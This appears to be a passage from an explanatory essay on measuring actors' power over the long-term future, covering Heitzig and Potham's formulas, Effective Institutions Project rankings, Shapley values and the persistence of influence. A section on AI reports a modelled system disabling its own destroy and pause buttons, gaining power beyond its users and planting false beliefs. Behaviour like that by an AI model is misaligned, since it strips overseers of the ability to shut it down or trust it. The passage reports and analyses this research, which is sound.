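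Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores into a score for a whole population:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person h. This form follows from axioms too. Among other things, they require that everyone count alike, that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave the score unchanged, and that the score rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. The number ξ sets how strongly the score penalises inequality. It can be any positive number in the 2026 paper. In 2025 they recommended at least 1 and used exactly 1.

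With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have P = −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1. If one person has 4 bits and the other has none, P = −log₂(1/16 + 1), or about −0.09. The equal pair scores far higher, although both pairs have 4 bits in total and the unequal pair has more options between them, since one person can choose from 16 outcomes. With ξ = 0.1, the scores are almost the same, −0.80 and −0.81, so the size of the penalty for inequality depends largely on the chosen ξ.

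The parameter also limits how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss. With ξ = 1, taking away someone's last bit lowers the score even if another person with one bit becomes all-powerful as a result. With ξ = 3, it lowers the score even if seven people with one bit each become all-powerful.

The last formula covers all future times and allows for uncertainty about which future will happen:

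$$L(s_t)=-\log_2 E\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Bigr)^{\rho}\Bigr]$$

Here η penalises power that rises and falls over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty. At each of these two stages, the axioms permit three kinds of formula, including ones that would favour variation or uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham chose formulas that penalise both, so this part of the measure depends on their values as well as on the axioms.

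The discount factor $\gamma_r$ also has to be below 1. At 0.99 per year, power in 200 years counts for 13% as much as power today, and power in 1,000 years for about 0.004%. An analyst interested in the distant future would therefore need a factor extremely close to 1.

A bigger difficulty is that the formulas work properly only for a fixed list of people and a fixed period. Each extra person adds a positive amount inside the logarithm and so lowers the score. If everyone has 2 bits and ξ is 1, eight billion people score 3 bits lower than one billion. Extra time has the same effect. Suppose one person has 2 bits in each of ten decades, the other parameters are 1, and discounting is negligible. The sum is 10 × 1/4 = 2.5, so L is about −1.3. If the person dies at once and the model counts only one decade, at 0 bits, the sum is 1 and L is 0, so dying scores better than living for ten decades.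 If the model still counts all ten decades at 0 bits, L is about −3.3 and dying scores worse.

To study human extinction with this measure, an analyst would have to keep dead people on the list for as long as they might have lived. The analyst would also have to decide whether to list people who would never be born because of the extinction. Heitzig and Potham expect questions of population ethics to arise in very large settings, as they do in welfare theory, but their axioms don't resolve these questions.

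### How an AI system might act on the measure

Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI system should "softly" maximise L, meaning that it would usually prefer actions with higher scores but would not always choose the highest. They recommend this because the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power. They prove several results about such a system, all in small idealised models.

The system would limit how many options it offers people. With ζ = 2, the best number is about $e^{\beta}-1$, where β measures how reliably a person picks the option they want. If β is 3, this is about 19 options, and the person would pick the one they want just over half the time. The system would also ask people to confirm orders that might be mistakes. In one example, where people make errors 10% of the time, it asks once before obeying. It would also commit in advance to predictable responses to commands,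 because people can plan better if they know what it will do.

The results on switching the system off are more troubling. In the model, a person has more power while the AI is running, because it helps them. The AI decides whether to leave a pause button and a destroy button working. In most cases it disables only the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently. In one simulation, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. If there is an appreciable chance that the person would use the destroy button, the AI disables it, and also disables the pause button if the chance of a pause at each step is above about 1 in 11. A system designed to protect human power would thus take away people's power to get rid of it, based on its own estimate of how helpful it is.

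Heitzig and Potham also predict other behaviour, with arguments but no proofs. They expect the system to follow useful social norms, divide resources fairly evenly and hesitate to give people the means to harm others. They also expect some less welcome behaviour. The system might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate.

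The experimental evidence is slight. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from part of the space. The robot had no information about where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the measure can produce helpful behaviour in a very simple world with one person. The 2026 paper leaves larger tests to a planned companion paper.

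### Trivial goals

In the pause-button model, being able to destroy the AI is worth one bit, the same as any other choice between two certain outcomes. This follows from the axiom that goals are interchangeable. The axiom keeps the analyst's values out of the measure, but it also makes trivial goals count as much as the survival of humanity. The soft-drink firm would have 10 bits if it could launch any one of 1,024 new drinks, while Arkhipov would have had 1 bit if he could have ensured either that the torpedo was fired or that it was not.

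The score also depends on how finely the analyst divides goals. "Sell a new drink" is one goal, but it becomes hundreds if the analyst counts each flavour and bottle size separately. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this can distort the measure and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. This would prevent analysts from skewing the result through their choice of goals. However, two futures that differ only in the colour of a bottle cap would count as two goals, so trivial differences would account for most of the score.

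Adding goals can reverse a ranking even when neither government's abilities change. In the earlier example of the veto and the boost, if each of the four futures is a goal and ζ = 2, the veto gives a 1/3 chance of any chosen future and scores about −1.2 bits, while the boost gives a 1/2 chance and scores 0. If we add four more goals, each to avoid a different one of the futures, the veto makes any one of these certain and the boost gives it a 5/6 chance. The scores become about 2.2 bits for the veto and 1.9 for the boost.

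Another problem is that the measure counts goals that will be met whatever the actor does. Capability is the probability of getting what one wants, and unlike Dahl's measure, it does not subtract the probability of getting it without trying. If the list contains 1,024 overlapping goals that are all bound to be met, such as the sun rising tomorrow and the sun rising the day after, even the prisoner in his cell has 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham (2025) suggest a list on which every course of events satisfies exactly one goal. This solves the problem because at most one goal can then be inevitable. But such a list cannot include many natural goals together, such as avoiding extinction and avoiding dictatorship, because a single future can satisfy both.

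The choice of goals matters even more if an AI system makes it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system maximising this kind of power could game its own list of goals, for instance by adding easy ones.

One remedy is to give each goal a weight $w_g$ and use

$$\log_2\sum_g w_g\,C_g^{\,2}$$

Heitzig and Potham mention a similar approach, in which an AI system would weight goals by how likely people are to have them. An analyst studying the long-term future would instead weight goals by their importance. If avoiding nuclear war counted a million times as much as launching a particular drink, Arkhipov would score far higher than the firm. But the measure would lose the neutrality that made it attractive, and the ranking would depend mainly on the weights.

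Even with agreed goals and weights, analysts would have to estimate how likely each actor is to attain every goal, given how the others would respond. They often can't do this even for one goal, such as winning a particular war. None of the papers discussed here calculates such a score for a real government or company. Heitzig and Potham note that one could define a group's power by the goals its members could attain together, but they don't develop the idea. They also leave out people's ability to change how much power others have, which is a large part of what governments do.

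### Comparisons that need no list of goals

Some comparisons don't require a list or any weights. Tarsney describes an actor's situation by the set of "lotteries" available to it, where a lottery gives a probability to every possible outcome. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. In symbols, situation i gives more power than situation j if

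$$\mathcal{L}(j)\subset\mathcal{L}(i)$$

Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose i than j. If i expands the set in every direction, so that the agent could do better whatever its goals, the agent is almost certain to choose i.

Several familiar ideas about power fit this definition. Death leaves an actor with a single lottery, which it could also get by staying alive and doing nothing, so survival gives at least as much power as death. Free information can't reduce power, because the actor could ignore it. More money or energy may expand the set in every direction, although Tarsney says this requires considerable idealisation.

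The definition's weakness is that it leaves most pairs of situations unranked, because real choices usually open some options and close others. A politician who becomes head of government can do many new things but can no longer lead a quiet private life. The veto and the boost are unranked too, since each offers lotteries that the other lacks. Tarsney also considers looser definitions that treat all outcomes as interchangeable, so that being able to guarantee either A or B gives as much power as being able to guarantee either C or D. These rank more pairs, but the objection about trivial goals applies again because they ignore the differences between outcomes.

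He proves that no definition can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose, unless one assumes more about the agent's goals. This result bears on the claim that AI systems will seek power whatever their goals are. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim but thinks it may not predict much. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further, arguing that neither the existing theorems nor the informal arguments establish a version strong enough to support fears of existential catastrophe. Researchers can still use these definitions to describe what an actor could do, as opposed to what it will try to do.

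Actors are easier to compare when one of them has extreme power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An actor with absolute power can obtain every possible lottery, so no other situation offers more, whatever the actor wants. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. We can therefore rank a government or AI system that could dictate nearly everything about the future above almost any ordinary actor without listing or weighting its goals.

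Even absolute power depends on what other people would do. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another proposed. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, because each could get any topping with certainty. Governments that disagree about nuclear weapons would not defer to each other in this way, so they can't all have absolute power over whether the weapons remain.

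## Estimating an actor's effect on existential risk

An analyst can avoid listing an actor's possible goals by estimating how much the expected value of the long-term future depends on what the actor does. On this measure, the soft-drink firm scores close to zero however many drinks it could launch. The analyst still needs a view about which futures are better.

### The best-to-worst range

Let V be the value of the long-term future, and let a range over the choices that an actor could knowingly make. The simplest measure of the actor's power is the gap between its best and worst choices:

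$$\text{Range}=\max_a E[V\mid a]-\min_a E[V\mid a]$$

Each expectation must account for how everyone else would respond. If V is 1 when humanity avoids an existential catastrophe and 0 when it doesn't, the range is the difference between the highest and lowest chance of catastrophe the actor could bring about. Unforeseeable accidents don't affect the range, so it is about zero for Greaves's helper at the roadside.

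The range has two halves. If $a_0$ is a baseline choice, such as doing nothing, then

$$\text{Range}=\underbrace{\max_a E[V\mid a]-E[V\mid a_0]}_{\text{power to prevent}}+\underbrace{E[V\mid a_0]-\min_a E[V\mid a]}_{\text{power to cause}}$$

An actor can have a lot of one and little of the other. Suppose the baseline chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 10%. A cult keeps a stolen, dangerous pathogen in a freezer, and a government agency stockpiles vaccines.

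| Actor | Lowest chance it could bring about | Highest chance it could bring about | Power to prevent | Power to cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cult | 10% | 30% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Vaccine agency | 6% | 11% | 4 points | 1 point |

The cult has four times the agency's range, but nobody trying to make humanity safer would fund its expansion. Some capabilities allow an actor both to raise and to lower the risk. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a country able to steer asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

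The baseline determines how the range divides into power to cause a catastrophe and power to prevent one. If the baseline is that the cult is about to release the pathogen, the chance of catastrophe starts at 30%. The cult then has 20 percentage points of power to prevent a catastrophe and none to cause one, although its options are the same. Similarly, a space agency that always launches at dangerous asteroids can reduce the risk compared with doing nothing, but can only increase it compared with its normal behaviour. The choice of baseline doesn't change the total range, but an analyst who reports the two parts separately has to state which baseline they used.

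Deciding which choices are feasible is harder. A president might be able to order an all-out nuclear strike when there is no crisis, but would almost certainly not do it. The range counts that option in full. This is right if power is an ability, but it makes the range a poor forecast of danger. If the president's worst choice would raise the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of the president making it, that possibility adds only 0.02 percentage points to the total risk.

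### The Effective Institutions Project's questions

The Effective Institutions Project, a working group that tries to improve how powerful organisations make decisions, published a framework in 2021 for estimating such effects. It covers formally organised groups, usually with some legal identity, which excludes looser groups like "the media". One version is for evaluating a specific reform of an institution. The other, which is more relevant here, is for comparing many institutions without knowing much about any of them.

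An analyst using the comparative version starts by asking whether the institution's decisions materially affect any particular existential risk, such as nuclear war, artificial general intelligence or a global pandemic. For each one, the analyst estimates its probability $p_k$ over the next century and the share $s_k$ of that probability that the institution could reasonably influence. The analyst then does the same for all remaining existential risks together, including those that nobody has identified yet. The total is the existential risk attributable to the institution:

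$$A=\sum_k p_k\,s_k$$

The remaining questions are about reform. Suppose that the institution does end up in a position to determine humanity's fate. The analyst estimates what proportion m of the danger deliberate efforts to improve its decisions could remove, and what proportion c of that benefit other reformers would achieve anyway. The potential gain from getting involved is

$$U=A\times m\times(1-c)$$

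Only A is an estimate of power. U is an estimate of how much good reformers could do, so an institution that already made excellent decisions would have a U near zero, no matter how powerful it was.

A also differs from the range. Since $s_k$ is a share of the existing probability, an institution can't score more than 1 percentage point for a risk with a 1% chance of happening, even if it could make that catastrophe almost certain. The cult with the freezer would therefore get a low score as long as it seemed unlikely to use the pathogen. A measures how much of the currently expected risk depends on the institution, so it misses most of the power to cause a catastrophe that nobody expects. It also leaves out the power to make a good future better.

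The Effective Institutions Project comes closer to estimating the range in its separate questions about near-term welfare, which use wellbeing-adjusted life-years (WELLBYs). The analyst estimates how many WELLBYs are "at stake" in an institution's decisions, meaning the difference between its plausible best and worst performance. The analyst does this for a typical year and an extreme one, then estimates how many of the next ten years will be extreme. The framework's example is the US military in a nuclear conflict compared with an uneventful year of peace.

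Rare years can account for nearly all of an institution's power. Suppose a military's decisions put 1 million WELLBYs at stake in a typical year and 10 billion in a year with a nuclear conflict, and that the chance of such a conflict is 1 in 100 each year. Over ten years, we should expect 0.1 conflict years and 9.9 typical ones. The conflict years would contribute 1 billion WELLBYs to the expected total and the typical years 9.9 million, so about 99% of what is at stake comes from conflict years. Analysts could use the same method to estimate how much existential risk varies across the choices an institution might plausibly make.

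### The Food and Drug Administration

The framework's worked example for existential risk is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical treatments, oversees food safety and influences about a quarter of American consumer spending. The Effective Institutions Project chose it because the agency had to make very consequential decisions quickly and with imperfect information during the COVID-19 pandemic. The proposed reform was a better agency-wide emergency protocol.

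The FDA could contribute to a catastrophe by approving a product that causes a disaster, or by rejecting or delaying one that would have stopped a crisis from growing. The first mistake involves its power to cause a catastrophe and the second its power to prevent one, but the calculation combines them. The last column of the table below multiplies the low estimates together and the high estimates together.

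| Risk | Chance over the next century | Share the FDA could influence | FDA's contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 0.0002% to 3% | 0.1% to 5% | almost 0 to 0.15 |
| Collapse of the food system | 0.005% to 1% | 0.01% to 0.5% | almost 0 to 0.005 |
| All other existential risks | 1% to 16% | 0.001% to 0.1% | 0.00001 to 0.016 |
| **Total** | | | **0.00001 to 0.171** |

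The probabilities come mostly from a database of existential risk estimates that the researcher Michael Aird compiled. The shares are guesses. The share for pandemics is based on the FDA's major role in how COVID-19 went in one of the world's largest countries. The share for food is ten times lower because many food crises might not involve the FDA.

The high total is about 17,000 times the low one. Pandemics make up almost nine-tenths of the high total, which would be right only if all six high estimates were right. The Effective Institutions Project describes 0.171 percentage points as up to a 1-in-600 chance of determining humanity's future, and considers 1 in 10,000 more plausible. This description is a little imprecise, because a 1-in-60 chance of changing the probability of survival by 10 percentage points would also give about 0.171 points.

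For the second half of the calculation, the case study supposes that reform could remove 60% of the FDA's contribution, because good decisions are already part of its mission and fairly simple measures such as better scenario planning might help a lot. It supposes that others would achieve half of this anyway. The largest possible gain is therefore

$$0.171\times 0.6\times 0.5\approx 0.05\text{ percentage points}$$

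The case study gives 0.0001 to 0.001 percentage points as the more likely gain. This doesn't fit the figure of 1 in 10,000, which is 0.01 percentage points and would give a gain of 0.003 percentage points after the same two steps. The mismatch matters little because the ranges are so wide, but it suggests that few digits of these estimates can be trusted.

The calculation is still useful because it lets critics identify which number they dispute. They might raise the 5% if they think vaccine approval would decide whether civilisation survived an engineered pandemic, or lower it if they think other countries' regulators would step in.

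### Ranking the world's institutions

In 2022 the Effective Institutions Project used the framework to compare institutions around the world. The team, led by Ian David Moss, first compiled a list of 1,207 candidates from existing lists of large employers, foundations, universities and companies, and added government bodies and political parties. It also tallied the institutions that members of 55 recent global commissions came from. It then asked 92 experts, including scholars, retired politicians and diplomats, foundation executives and journalists, to nominate at least five of the most powerful or influential institutions in the world. Thirty replied, and more than a third of them named each of these four: the US presidency or executive branch, the US Congress, the Chinese Communist Party or government, and Meta.

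The team narrowed the candidates to 77 and wrote profiles of 41. Of these, 24 relied on desk research by people with no special knowledge of the institution. The other 17 had a knowledgeable author, a review by an outside expert, or both. None met the team's highest standard, review by several outside experts. The team then used a model with more than 1,700 variables to estimate what a well-designed effort costing about $100 million could achieve at each institution.

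The top ten for reducing existential risk over the next century, in no particular order, were:

| Type | Institutions |
|---|---|
| US government | Executive Office of the President, National Security Council, Congress |
| Other governments and parties | Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party, European Union |
| Companies | Alphabet, Amazon, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI |

All of them except Alphabet, the European Union and Congress were also in the top ten for improving wellbeing over the next decade. The Effective Institutions Project estimated that the chance of a disaster from which civilisation never recovers is about 8% over the century, and that improving all 41 institutions could reduce that chance by up to 1.2 percentage points. The top ten accounted for more than 70% of this potential reduction.

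This ranking is by U, not by power. When a reader asked why the funder Open Philanthropy was missing, Moss said it probably wouldn't have reached the top because it had little room for improvement and funders are usually at least one step away from the decisions that matter most. Only the second reason is about Open Philanthropy's power.

It is possible to work backwards from U to A for one institution. A reader who had studied the model understood it to say that reform could halve the existential risk from the Executive Office of the President, that 40% of this improvement would happen anyway, and that the remaining gain was 0.135 percentage points. If so, then

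$$A=\frac{0.135}{0.5\times 0.6}=0.45\text{ percentage points}$$

Moss corrected the reader about the costs but didn't dispute these figures. In the model, the president's office therefore seems to account for about 6% of all existential risk, 45 times the more plausible estimate for the FDA. That ratio comes closer to measuring relative power than anything in the published ranking, although every step of the calculation relies on guesses.

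### What the numbers can bear

The Effective Institutions Project asked readers not to take its numbers literally. The exercise took 250 to 300 hours, and the team called errors and gaps virtually certain. It focused on making the relative rankings defensible rather than getting the absolute numbers right. It also warned that the totals are upper limits, because no real campaign would achieve the whole potential gain and some might do harm.

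The most important limitation of the long-term ranking is its dependence on estimates of existential risk from AI. These were generally much higher in Aird's database than estimates for other risks, so organisations involved in AI dominated the ranking. The World Health Organization missed the long-term top ten because the estimates for pandemics were much lower. Since A is proportional to the probability of each risk, halving the estimate for AI would halve the part of every company's score that comes from AI. If the database includes too many researchers who are unusually worried about AI, as the team thought possible, the ranking is biased towards organisations involved in AI.

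The ranking is also out of date. It came out before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had around 250 employees, and it mentions Anthropic only as a new organisation founded by former OpenAI researchers.

Readers raised several objections when the Effective Institutions Project published the analysis. One was unwilling to change his views on the basis of calculations he couldn't see. Moss released the model, although he had worried that people would share it without its context. Another doubted that the model accounted for how hard institutions are to change, and mentioned Meta, whose leaders had largely withstood pressure from employees. Moss replied that the team had assumed larger, more bureaucratic institutions were harder to influence unless it had specific evidence otherwise. He admitted that he had once considered publishing only the survey, without the model, but said that varying the assumptions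 had taught him how robust the results were.

A third reader said that putting the US presidency and the Gates Foundation on one list was like comparing the Sun with the Moon. He added that Meta could spread information in ways that a president could not. Moss answered that differences in size and ability would arise even in a list of technology companies, and that they were a reason to compare institutions across sectors. Moss is right that a common outcome makes the comparison possible. Although Meta's reach and the president's command of the armed forces have no common unit, they can be compared by their effects on the probability of a catastrophe.

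The most damaging objection was to the claim that opportunities are concentrated in a few institutions. A reader pointed out that the model covered only institutions the team had already selected as powerful, so it couldn't show whether many small opportunities existed elsewhere. Moss said he would be surprised if the top ten's share fell below about 55% when the team extended the model to all 77 institutions on its shortlist. But he called the claim a working hypothesis and said his confidence in it was moderately low. Extending the model doesn't answer the objection, because the other 36 institutions were shortlisted for much the same reasons as the first 41. Testing the claim would require scoring some institutions that nobody had nominated, and the reader suggested business schools and the office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention.

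### Asking experts again

The Effective Institutions Project surveyed its network of experts a second time in the summer of 2024. Nearly half of respondents named the US President, Congress or both among their top five institutions. The US federal government was the top answer in both surveys, and the project reports the same answer from animal welfare advocates, people working in global development and experts across the Global South. In December 2024, the project said a full update of the 2022 analysis was forthcoming.

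The agreement between such different people makes it less likely that the result comes from one group's preoccupation with AI or national security. But these surveys measure reputation, so they have the weakness that Dahl found in the study of Regional City. People who name Congress may be thinking of its budget, its effect on trade or its place in the news. A count of nominations also doesn't measure how far apart first and second place are in power. If every expert thought Congress was slightly more powerful than the European Union, Congress would get every first-place vote.

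Along with the survey results, the Effective Institutions Project published best and worst cases for the US government over the following four years. In the worst case for AI, the government would invest heavily in military uses of artificial general intelligence, start an arms race with China and leave companies almost unregulated. In the best case, it would audit leading companies' models before release and avoid needless escalation with China. The project made its forecasts on a scale from 0 to 10, with the worst case at 1 and the best at 9. In December 2024, its forecasts were 6 for AI and for national security, 5 for global health and for the government's capacity, and 4 for democracy and the rule of law.

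These scores show where the project expected events to fall between the best and worst cases, but not how far apart those cases are, so a town council and a nuclear power could both get a 6. To turn the scenarios into a measure of power, someone would have to estimate how likely an existential catastrophe is in each and subtract.

### Two keys

Such estimates can be misleading when several actors contribute to the same outcome. Suppose a missile launch would cause an existential catastrophe, two officers must both turn their keys to launch it, and both will do so. Either officer could prevent the launch by refusing, so each accounts for the whole catastrophe, and their shares add up to 200%. Now suppose one key is enough and both officers will still turn theirs. Neither can prevent the launch by refusing alone, so each has a share of zero, even though there would be no launch if both refused.

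Neither result is a mistake. Each is a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens given an actor's choice and what would have happened had it chosen otherwise, and counterfactual effects don't have to add up to 100%. They also depend on what the other officer will do. If the other officer turns the key with probability q, then one officer's choice changes the chance of a launch by

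$$q\ \text{ if both keys are necessary,}\qquad 1-q\ \text{ if either is enough}$$

When q is 1, these are the 100% and 0% above. When q is 0.9, they are 90% and 10%.

The same problem affects institutions. Suppose the United States and Russia could each remove 80% of the risk of a nuclear war between them by behaving as well as possible. Both estimates could be correct, but an analyst who added them would conclude that the two governments were responsible for 160% of the risk. The Effective Institutions Project lists dividing responsibility among institutions that decide jointly, or that contain one another, as one of its difficult judgment calls. When a parent institution and one of its parts both appeared, the project tried to credit the parent only for its direct influence over that part, such as choosing the part's leader. This reduces double-counting between Alphabet and DeepMind, but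 it doesn't help with two independent governments. If the 1.2 points for all 41 institutions is a simple sum, it may count some averted catastrophes more than once.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a joint result so that the shares always add up to the total. The Shapley-Shubik index is the same calculation applied to votes. An actor's Shapley value is the average difference it makes to the result when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the actors could join. If N is the set of n actors and v(S) is the result when only the actors in S take part, then actor i's share is

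$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Two officers can turn their keys in only two orders. If both keys are necessary, the second officer to turn a key gets all the credit. If either key is enough, the first officer does. Each officer goes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets 50% of the credit on average under both rules.

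The method also works when actors only change probabilities. Suppose two governments can each set up a system for detecting pandemics early. The risk of an existential catastrophe is 10% without either system, 7% with only the first, 8% with only the second and 6% with both. Once both exist, abandoning the first would add 2 percentage points of risk and abandoning the second would add 1, which leaves 1 point of the total reduction of 4 unassigned. The Shapley value divides all 4 points between the governments by averaging what each contributes when it acts before the other and when it acts after it. The first government gets 2.5 points, the average of 3 and 2, and the second gets 1.5, the average of 2 and 1.

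Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, actors with interchangeable roles get equal shares, an actor that never makes a difference gets nothing, and when two separate results are added together, so are the shares. Anyone who accepts these conditions has a fair way to divide credit or blame and can add up the shares of several institutions without counting anything twice.

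But the Shapley value is a poor substitute for the range because, like the voting power indices, it can hide what each actor can do. Each officer gets 50% whether a launch requires both keys or only one, even though either officer can prevent a launch alone in the first case and cause one alone in the second. Someone with time to persuade only one officer not to launch would therefore prevent a launch if both keys were required, but not if one were enough.

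The shares also depend on whom the analyst includes. If a launch also requires a technician to open the silo, including the technician gives each of the three people a third. Each officer's share falls from a half to a third, although either can stop the launch just as before. Counting the White House as one actor or as several offices could change a ranking in the same way.

An actor also cannot settle what to do next by comparing shares of credit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a hundred trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place on the platform. Your equal share of the credit for saving the miners would be 25 lives, which is more than ten, but going elsewhere would save 110 people in total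 instead of 100.

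## How long an actor's influence lasts

An actor's power over the long-term future depends on how long their effects last, and the power they have while in office may be a poor guide to that. Mary I of England had as much power over other people's conduct as anyone in the country. She had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. But she died in 1558, and within a year her half-sister Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass and begun penalising people who missed Anglican services.

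Some purges had more lasting effects than others. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. The Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia in the 1970s, but Vietnam drove them from power in 1979, and most Cambodians are Buddhists today. The philosopher William MacAskill cites these purges in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) as evidence that rulers often try to entrench their values. One likely reason the results differed is the length of each persecution. The persecution of the Cathars lasted longer than a human life, so eventually nobody was left to teach the religion. When the Khmer Rouge fell, most Cambodian adults had grown up as Buddhists.

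*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social change among the past causes of instability. Mary's death ended her policy, and foreign intervention ended the Khmer Rouge's.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, split the long-run value of an event into three factors. Suppose an actor's choice affects some feature of the world, such as a law protecting free speech. Let T be how long the feature lasts given that choice, and V the total value it contributes. ΔT and ΔV are the differences the choice makes to T and V, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then

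$$\text{Significance}=\frac{\Delta V}{\Delta T}\qquad \text{Persistence}=T\qquad \text{Contingency}=\frac{\Delta T}{T}$$

Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency gives ΔV, because T and ΔT cancel. Suppose a government passes a free speech law that lasts 200 years and is worth 2 units of value a year. Without that government, another would have passed the same law 150 years later, so people would have had it for only the last 50 years. Persistence is 200 years and contingency is 150/200, or 0.75. Their product is the 150 years of free speech that the first government added, and multiplying by the significance of 2 gives 300 units.

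A choice can have a large and lasting result but low contingency. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. The telephone changed the world for well over a century, but it would probably have been invented at about the same time without Bell.

Significance is harder to interpret when a feature's value changes over time. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a feature contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods, an average of 3.75. It would have been present in the second and third periods anyway, so the event adds only the 1 + 8 = 9 units from the first and fourth. Significance is therefore 9/2 = 4.5, which is higher than the feature's average value. To avoid this mismatch, they also offer a version in which significance is V/T and contingency is ΔV/V. Significance then doesn't depend on what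 would have happened otherwise, but contingency becomes harder to estimate.

Uncertainty can cause much larger errors. Suppose a reform is worth 1 unit a year, and there is a 50% chance that society is ready for it. If society is ready, the reform will last 1,000 years but would have happened now anyway. If not, it depends entirely on the reformer and will last only 10 years. The expected gain is half of 10, or 5 units. Multiplying the average persistence of 505 years by the average contingency of 0.5 gives 252.5 units, about fifty times too much. The correct method is to calculate the expected values of T and ΔT before dividing, which gives a contingency of 5/505, or about 1%.

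An analyst can measure an actor's power this way by comparing its best choice with its worst. ΔV is then the difference in one feature of the future between those two choices.

### The arithmetic of decay

The simplest model of persistence gives an effect the same chance p of ending every year. The chance that it survives n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, and adding up these chances gives its average duration:

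$$1+(1-p)+(1-p)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{p}$$

Suppose one minister creates a popular subsidy and another adds a minor right to the constitution.

| | Value per year | Yearly chance of ending | Average duration | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 10 | 10% | 10 years | 100 |
| Constitutional right | 1 | 0.01% | 10,000 years | 10,000 |

The right does a tenth as much good each year, but it is a thousand times less likely to end in any given year, so the total good it can be expected to do is a hundred times as great.

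This calculation assumes that nobody else would ever have added the right. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, therefore requires "complement persistence" as well, meaning that the alternative state would also have lasted. If there is a yearly chance q that a world without the right would gain it, the average duration of the difference falls to

$$\frac{1}{p+q}$$

With q at 1%, the difference lasts about 99 years instead of 10,000, and the subsidy becomes slightly more valuable than the right. Outside events can also end a difference. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events", according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper. For example, preventing a deadly pandemic this year makes no further difference once an asteroid has killed everyone.

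The value of p is very hard to estimate. The US Constitution has been in force since 1789. It had about a 9% chance of surviving this long if p is 1%, and a 98% chance if p is 0.01%. Its survival is evidence for the lower figure, but it doesn't rule out the higher one, which would make its expected future a hundred times shorter. Averaging the possible values of p underestimates the expected duration. If p is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%, the average duration is 5,005 years, but the average value of p is about 5%, which would give only 20 years.

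The constant rate is itself often wrong. A ruler's policies become more fragile as the ruler ages, while a new regime that survives its first few years may use them to disarm its opponents. If h(t) is the rate at which an effect is liable to end at time t, its chance of lasting beyond t is

$$S(t)=\exp\left(-\int_0^t h(s)\,ds\right)$$

With a constant rate above zero, this chance shrinks towards zero. But *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) points out that an effect has a positive chance of lasting forever if the rate falls quickly enough for the integral to stay finite. Suppose a regime's rate of collapse is 5% a year in its first decade and halves every decade after that. The integral is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1, so the regime has a 37% chance of never collapsing. If the rate had stayed at 5%, the regime would almost certainly have collapsed within 200 years.

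An actor's influence can also last when the world doesn't stay in any one state. Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values get better or worse at random, one step at a time. Someone who improves them by one step raises their expected level by one step at every later time, even though the values keep changing.

### The wash-out objection

Many people who care about the distant future think they can affect it only by preventing extinction, because all their other effects will "wash out", leaving no predictable difference to the value of later times. MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. He also thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If both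 chances are exactly 50% and independent, human extinction leaves the region empty only a quarter of the time. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is therefore worth 75% less than if nobody would replace us. People who want to prevent extinction usually assume that a human civilisation would be better than the alternatives, so they already believe they can predict something about the quality of the distant future.

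His main reply is that the causes of past change may end. He assumes a reasonable chance that within our lifetimes people will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do people's intellectual work. He also assumes that AGI would greatly speed up the invention of other technologies. A dominant government could then train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, put it in control of the army and police, and store copies in several places. Officials could reload the original to check whether later versions still had the same goals. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle disputes about the US Constitution. Countries could enforce treaties in the same way.

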